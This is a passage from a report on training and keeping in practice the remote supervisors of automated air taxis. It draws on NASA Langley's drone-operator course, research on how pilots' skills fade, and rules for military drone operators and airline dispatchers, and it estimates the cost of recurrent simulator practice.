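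### A complete syllabus from NASA

NASA's Langley Research Center has published a full course for a related job, acting as pilot in command of a small drone from a control room. *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*, by Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, describes the course, which Langley developed in 2023 for its drone operators. Before the course, a safety pilot who could see the drone was responsible for it and could take over at any time. The operators flew an eight-propeller drone with MPATH, the NASA control software described earlier.

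| Stage | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | At least one hour in a simulator, plus experience in the field | Two lower operator qualifications, training in crew coordination and an FAA third-class medical examination |
| Introduction | Includes 20 minutes on software, 30 minutes of guided flight and a 40-minute check | Setting up the control station, battery and flight-time planning, flight boundaries, communication |
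| Normal flights in the simulator | 2½ hours | Routes, obstacles, landing sites, radio coverage, airspace and the automation's modes |
| Emergencies in the simulator | No separate figure | Nine faults and traffic conflicts in random order |
| Live flight | No separate figure | Exercises including manual control from the workstation, traffic avoidance and an encounter with another drone |

The simulator training took three four-hour sessions. Instructors found that trainees absorbed noticeably less after four hours. Only five people met the entry conditions. All five passed and then commanded three or four live flights each.

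In one of the emergencies, the trainee lost the main control link and had to switch to a backup station and order the drone home after 15 seconds. In another, a light airplane appeared on the separate traffic display but not on the drone's control screen, and the trainee had to bring the drone down to 200 feet. One scenario combined a GPS failure with wind that pushed the drone toward a boundary, where the trainee might have to cut the motors and let it fall. Sometimes the software steered around traffic by itself, and the trainee had to decide whether its maneuver was good enough.

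An air taxi supervisor would need a different list, which, among other changes, could not include dropping the aircraft. The Langley trainees also had more help. For a single drone, one person watched the radar equipment, another watched the airspace, and a range safety officer oversaw the operation. Twelve hours of simulator work for people who already held two qualifications is therefore a poor estimate of how long a newcomer would need to learn to supervise three air taxis.

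Langley's teaching method should transfer better than its timetable. Instructors made trainees explain each step of a procedure and the reason for it, which showed who knew the steps without understanding the system. The overconfident trainees were often those who had flown most recently and most often. They rushed, sometimes skipped steps and believed they already knew more than the course covered. This is only anecdotal evidence from five trainees, but it is worrying for a company whose supervisors will each handle thousands of uneventful flights a year, because they may become overconfident too.

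Trainees also forgot parts of the course when two or three weeks passed between sessions, and the instructors had to reteach some of it. People tend to forget new material faster than skills they have used for years, so an experienced supervisor might not need retraining every month. Revesz and colleagues did not report how much trainees remembered later. The instructors judged who was ready, and the researchers acknowledged that they needed objective measures of competence and a control group.

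### Which skills fade

Wisk, Reliable Robotics and, before Joby bought it, Xwing all removed hand-flying from the job, so their supervisors would have no manual flying skills to maintain. That avoids the problem behind the FAA's 2013 safety alert about airline pilots, but the skills supervisors still need may fade more easily than hand-flying skills.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could control the aircraft and scan their instruments fairly well, even when they said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

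Most of the skills a supervisor rarely uses are of this mental kind. The supervisor may have to work out from a screen what has failed, compare the landing site the software has chosen with the alternatives, and decide whether to overrule the software. By the earlier estimate, a supervisor with three aircraft would have to do this about once every 2.8 years. Some emergency procedures, such as switching to a backup link or quickly handing two aircraft to a colleague, would also go unused for long periods.

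Radio and coordination skills should last better because supervisors use them every day. In a Wisk poster (2024), the maintenance team validates each flight before the supervisor accepts it. A supervisor who handles four departures an hour is unlikely to forget that routine or how to answer a controller's takeoff release. But the same supervisor could handle 4,800 releases a year without ever telling a controller that an aircraft has lost its link and is about to cross another airport's approach path. If Wisk succeeds in cutting most radio calls, supervisors will also get less practice at the ordinary ones.

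### How often to practice

None of the three companies appears to have published a schedule of recurrent practice. Langley gave its remote operators a 90-day currency requirement, though Revesz and colleagues don't say what it involves. Under a similar rule, ordinary American pilots may carry passengers only if they have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days. A rule like that would do almost nothing to keep Wisk's supervisors in practice, because one with three busy taxis would satisfy it within an hour without using any of the skills at risk.

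The checks for charter pilots are a better model. These pilots take a knowledge test and a flight check every year, and those who command flights on instruments take a further check every six months. An examiner can include failures that the pilot has never encountered in service. A supervisor's check could use a set of simulated faults, with the supervisor explaining each decision as the Langley trainees did.

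Frequent practice need not cost much. Suppose each supervisor spent four hours in a simulator every three months and worked through nine faults each time. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, those 16 hours a year would cost $960 in the supervisor's time. A supervisor on watch for about 1,200 hours a year, with three aircraft, would cover 3,600 flight hours, so the practice would cost about 13 cents per half-hour flight, or 3 cents for each of four passengers. Instructors and simulators would add to this, perhaps several times over, but the total would still be small compared with the $5 per passenger saved in the earlier illustration by giving each supervisor three aircraft. Each supervisor would handle 36 practice faults a year, or about 100 for every real event that needed judgment.

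Supervisors who kept practicing the same nine faults, though, would mostly learn to handle those nine, and part of their job is to handle problems that no written procedure covers. Revesz and colleagues wanted a larger catalog that included rare and complicated situations, and a simulator that instructors could change during a session. The simulator they used needed an engineer on site to run it. An operator could add its own near misses to the catalog, which would also let other supervisors learn from one supervisor's unusual experience.

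### When the first supervisors leave

Supervisors who used to be pilots know things that their control center training did not teach them. A former cargo pilot who sees a Caravan climbing slowly through cloud may suspect ice on the wings before any alert appears. The same pilot can often tell from a controller's voice that it is a bad time to ask for a detour. When Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about automated plants in 1983, the people who supervised them had once run them by hand. She warned that later generations would not have those skills.

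The American military has used drone operators who had no previous flying career. The Air Force at first relied on experienced pilots for its large drones, but around 2010 it began training newcomers, who started in a light airplane before moving to simulators. The Army uses enlisted soldiers who aren't pilots to operate the Gray Eagle, a large drone that takes off and lands automatically. Newcomers can evidently learn to operate large drones, but neither service asked them to supervise three aircraft carrying passengers over a city.

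Cockpit experience may sometimes hinder a supervisor. A former pilot may expect to feel a fault through the seat, or may want to step in when the aircraft would do better left alone. Wisk's unpublished tests with pilots and non-pilots may show how much flying experience helps.

The rules for airline dispatchers offer a partial answer, because many dispatchers have never been pilots either. The FAA normally requires them to spend about five hours a year observing flights from the cockpit, or to observe simulator training instead. Wisk's aircraft has no cockpit, but Archer is also developing the piloted Midnight, and a supervisor could ride in it over the same routes. Reliable's recruits could sit beside the pilots of its airline's Caravans while those aircraft still carry pilots.
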